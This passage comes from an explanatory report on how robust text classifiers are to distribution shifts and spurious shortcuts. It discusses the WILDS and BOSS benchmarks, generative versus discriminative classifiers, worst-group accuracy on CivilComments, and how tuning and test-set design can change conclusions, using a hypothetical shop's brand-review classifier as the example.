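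*WILDS* couldn't make this comparison for its two text datasets because each group or reviewer contributes too few examples. It compares the average with a low-scoring group instead, so small samples are still a problem. If every Amazon reviewer had a true accuracy of 71.9% and 50 test reviews, the 10th-percentile accuracy would still be about 64% by chance. Some of the remaining gap may reflect how reviewers use stars. In one five-star review, the buyer complains that the colour of a pair of shoes fades very quickly, and a classifier might reasonably predict four stars.

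BOSS is a collection of 20 datasets covering five tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and inference. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that earlier benchmarks used shifts that were too easy. For each task they chose a large, varied training set and three test sets from different kinds of sources, preferring those that caused the largest drop in accuracy. In their experiment for choosing the sentiment test sets, the model trained on Amazon reviews scored 92.7% on IMDB film reviews and 89.3% on Yelp. They left IMDB and Yelp out of the benchmark, so its scores measure performance under difficult shifts rather than typical ones.

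Similarity between texts was a poor guide to difficulty. The Amazon reviews scored 57.3 out of 100 for similarity to the deliberately difficult sentences and 49.2 for similarity to the Yelp reviews, yet accuracy was 42 points lower on the difficult sentences than on the Yelp reviews. A shop therefore can't assume a new source is safe just because its reviews look familiar.

Models that were more accurate on the original data were usually more accurate on the new sentiment data too, but accuracy on the new data rose more slowly, so the gap widened as models improved. For models trained on MultiNLI and tested on an adversarial inference set, accuracy on the adversarial set first fell and then rose as accuracy on MultiNLI improved. Five methods designed to improve robustness did not significantly outperform ordinary training overall.

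### What recent tests say about newer models

BOSS also compared fine-tuned models with the large language models of 2023. Given enough training data, the fine-tuned models were much better on the original source, but large models given only a few examples in the prompt did better on new sources. This is a reason to prefer large models where a shift is likely, though the ones tested are now several generations old. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa performed similarly on HANS after training on MultiNLI.

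A brief search found no 2026 results from frontier models on these tests. Recent studies of shortcuts often use small models. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava tested UNMASK on BERT and RoBERTa as late as August 2026. A builder therefore can't use the benchmark scores to predict how a current large model will handle a brand name.

Kasa and colleagues investigated whether it matters if a classifier is discriminative or generative. A *discriminative* classifier estimates the probability of each label given the text. A *generative* one estimates how probable the whole text is under each label, then picks the label that fits best. Logistic regression is discriminative, while the additive Orvella classifier is a simple generative one because its weights come from how often each word occurs with each label.

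Earlier work, mostly on images, suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. Kasa and colleagues tested this by comparing a generative and a discriminative network of almost equal size on artificial data in which a spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network had the higher worst-group accuracy with small, medium and large training sets.

They then had a language model rewrite SST-2 sentences so that most positive ones were in youth slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. With a 90% correlation, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for a generative GPT-2, although both were about 90% accurate overall. These figures can't all come from the test the paper describes, which assigns styles at random. Each of the four sentiment-style groups would hold roughly a quarter of the sentences, so a model that failed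 completely on one could score at most about 75% overall. The 90% overall accuracy probably comes from data that kept the correlation.

On CivilComments, the pretrained models had the following worst-group accuracies:

| Model and method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, scoring the whole text under each label | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, predicting the label as the next token | 40.6% |
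| Masked language model, filling in the label | 50.0% |

The third method is closest to how people normally use a large language model as a classifier. It did worse than BERT here but better in a version trained from scratch (54.0% against 42.2%). Each text experiment used only one random starting point, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The artificial data are better evidence that scoring whole texts does not protect against shortcuts.

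### Choices that can reverse a conclusion

The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CivilComments varies widely between papers. It was 44.8% for BERT in the experiment by Kasa and colleagues, 56.0% for DistilBERT in *WILDS*, 59.0% for BERT in the tests by Ravuru and Srivastava, and 66.6% in the later WILDS comparison with unlabelled data. This 22-point range exceeds the gain from most remedies, so an improvement means little unless the same experiment also measured ordinary training.

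The result also depends on the kind of shift. *WILDS* tested group distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to reduce its loss on the worst group. On CivilComments, where the groups were known in advance, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. On Amazon reviews, where the test reviewers were all new, it scored 53.3%, and ordinary training scored 53.8%.

A test set in which the shortcut always points to the wrong label exaggerates the benefit of removing it. Suppose an ordinary classifier is right on 92% of reviews where the brand points to the correct label and 70% of those where it misleads, while an augmented classifier is right on 83% of both. The augmented classifier leads by 13 points if the brand misleads in every test review, but by only 2 points if it misleads in half of them.

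| Test data | Reviews where the brand misleads | Ordinary | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recall | 34% | 84.5% | 83% |
| After the recall | 66% | 77.5% | 83% |
| Complete reversal | 100% | 70% | 83% |

The augmented classifier leads by 13 points under complete reversal and by 5.5 after the recall, but it is slightly worse before the recall. Testers can easily create extremes like complete reversal with artificial shortcuts, such as the actors' names inserted into film reviews, and they know exactly which token is spurious. But an inserted word may be easier to learn than a natural one, and it lacks the associations that a famous brand acquires in pretraining.

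Tuning can also determine the result. Most remedies have an adjustable setting, such as the weight of a penalty or the number of edited copies. *WILDS* chose these settings on a separate set with a shift similar to the one in the test, such as photographs from a third group of cameras. This is fair if the builder will have labelled data of that kind, but a shop tuning its classifier before a recall has no reviews from after it. A method that needs such data to find its best setting may do much worse in practice.

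Choosing a setting on the test data itself is worse. Suppose the shop trains ten versions of the classifier, each with a true accuracy of 70% on negative Orvella reviews, and keeps the one that does best on its 20 examples. If the versions make independent errors, the winner will score about 85% on average without being any better than the others. Tuning on a fully reversed set also risks selecting a classifier that has learned to treat "Orvella" as a sign of a complaint. The shop should choose its settings on one set of shifted reviews and report the result on another.
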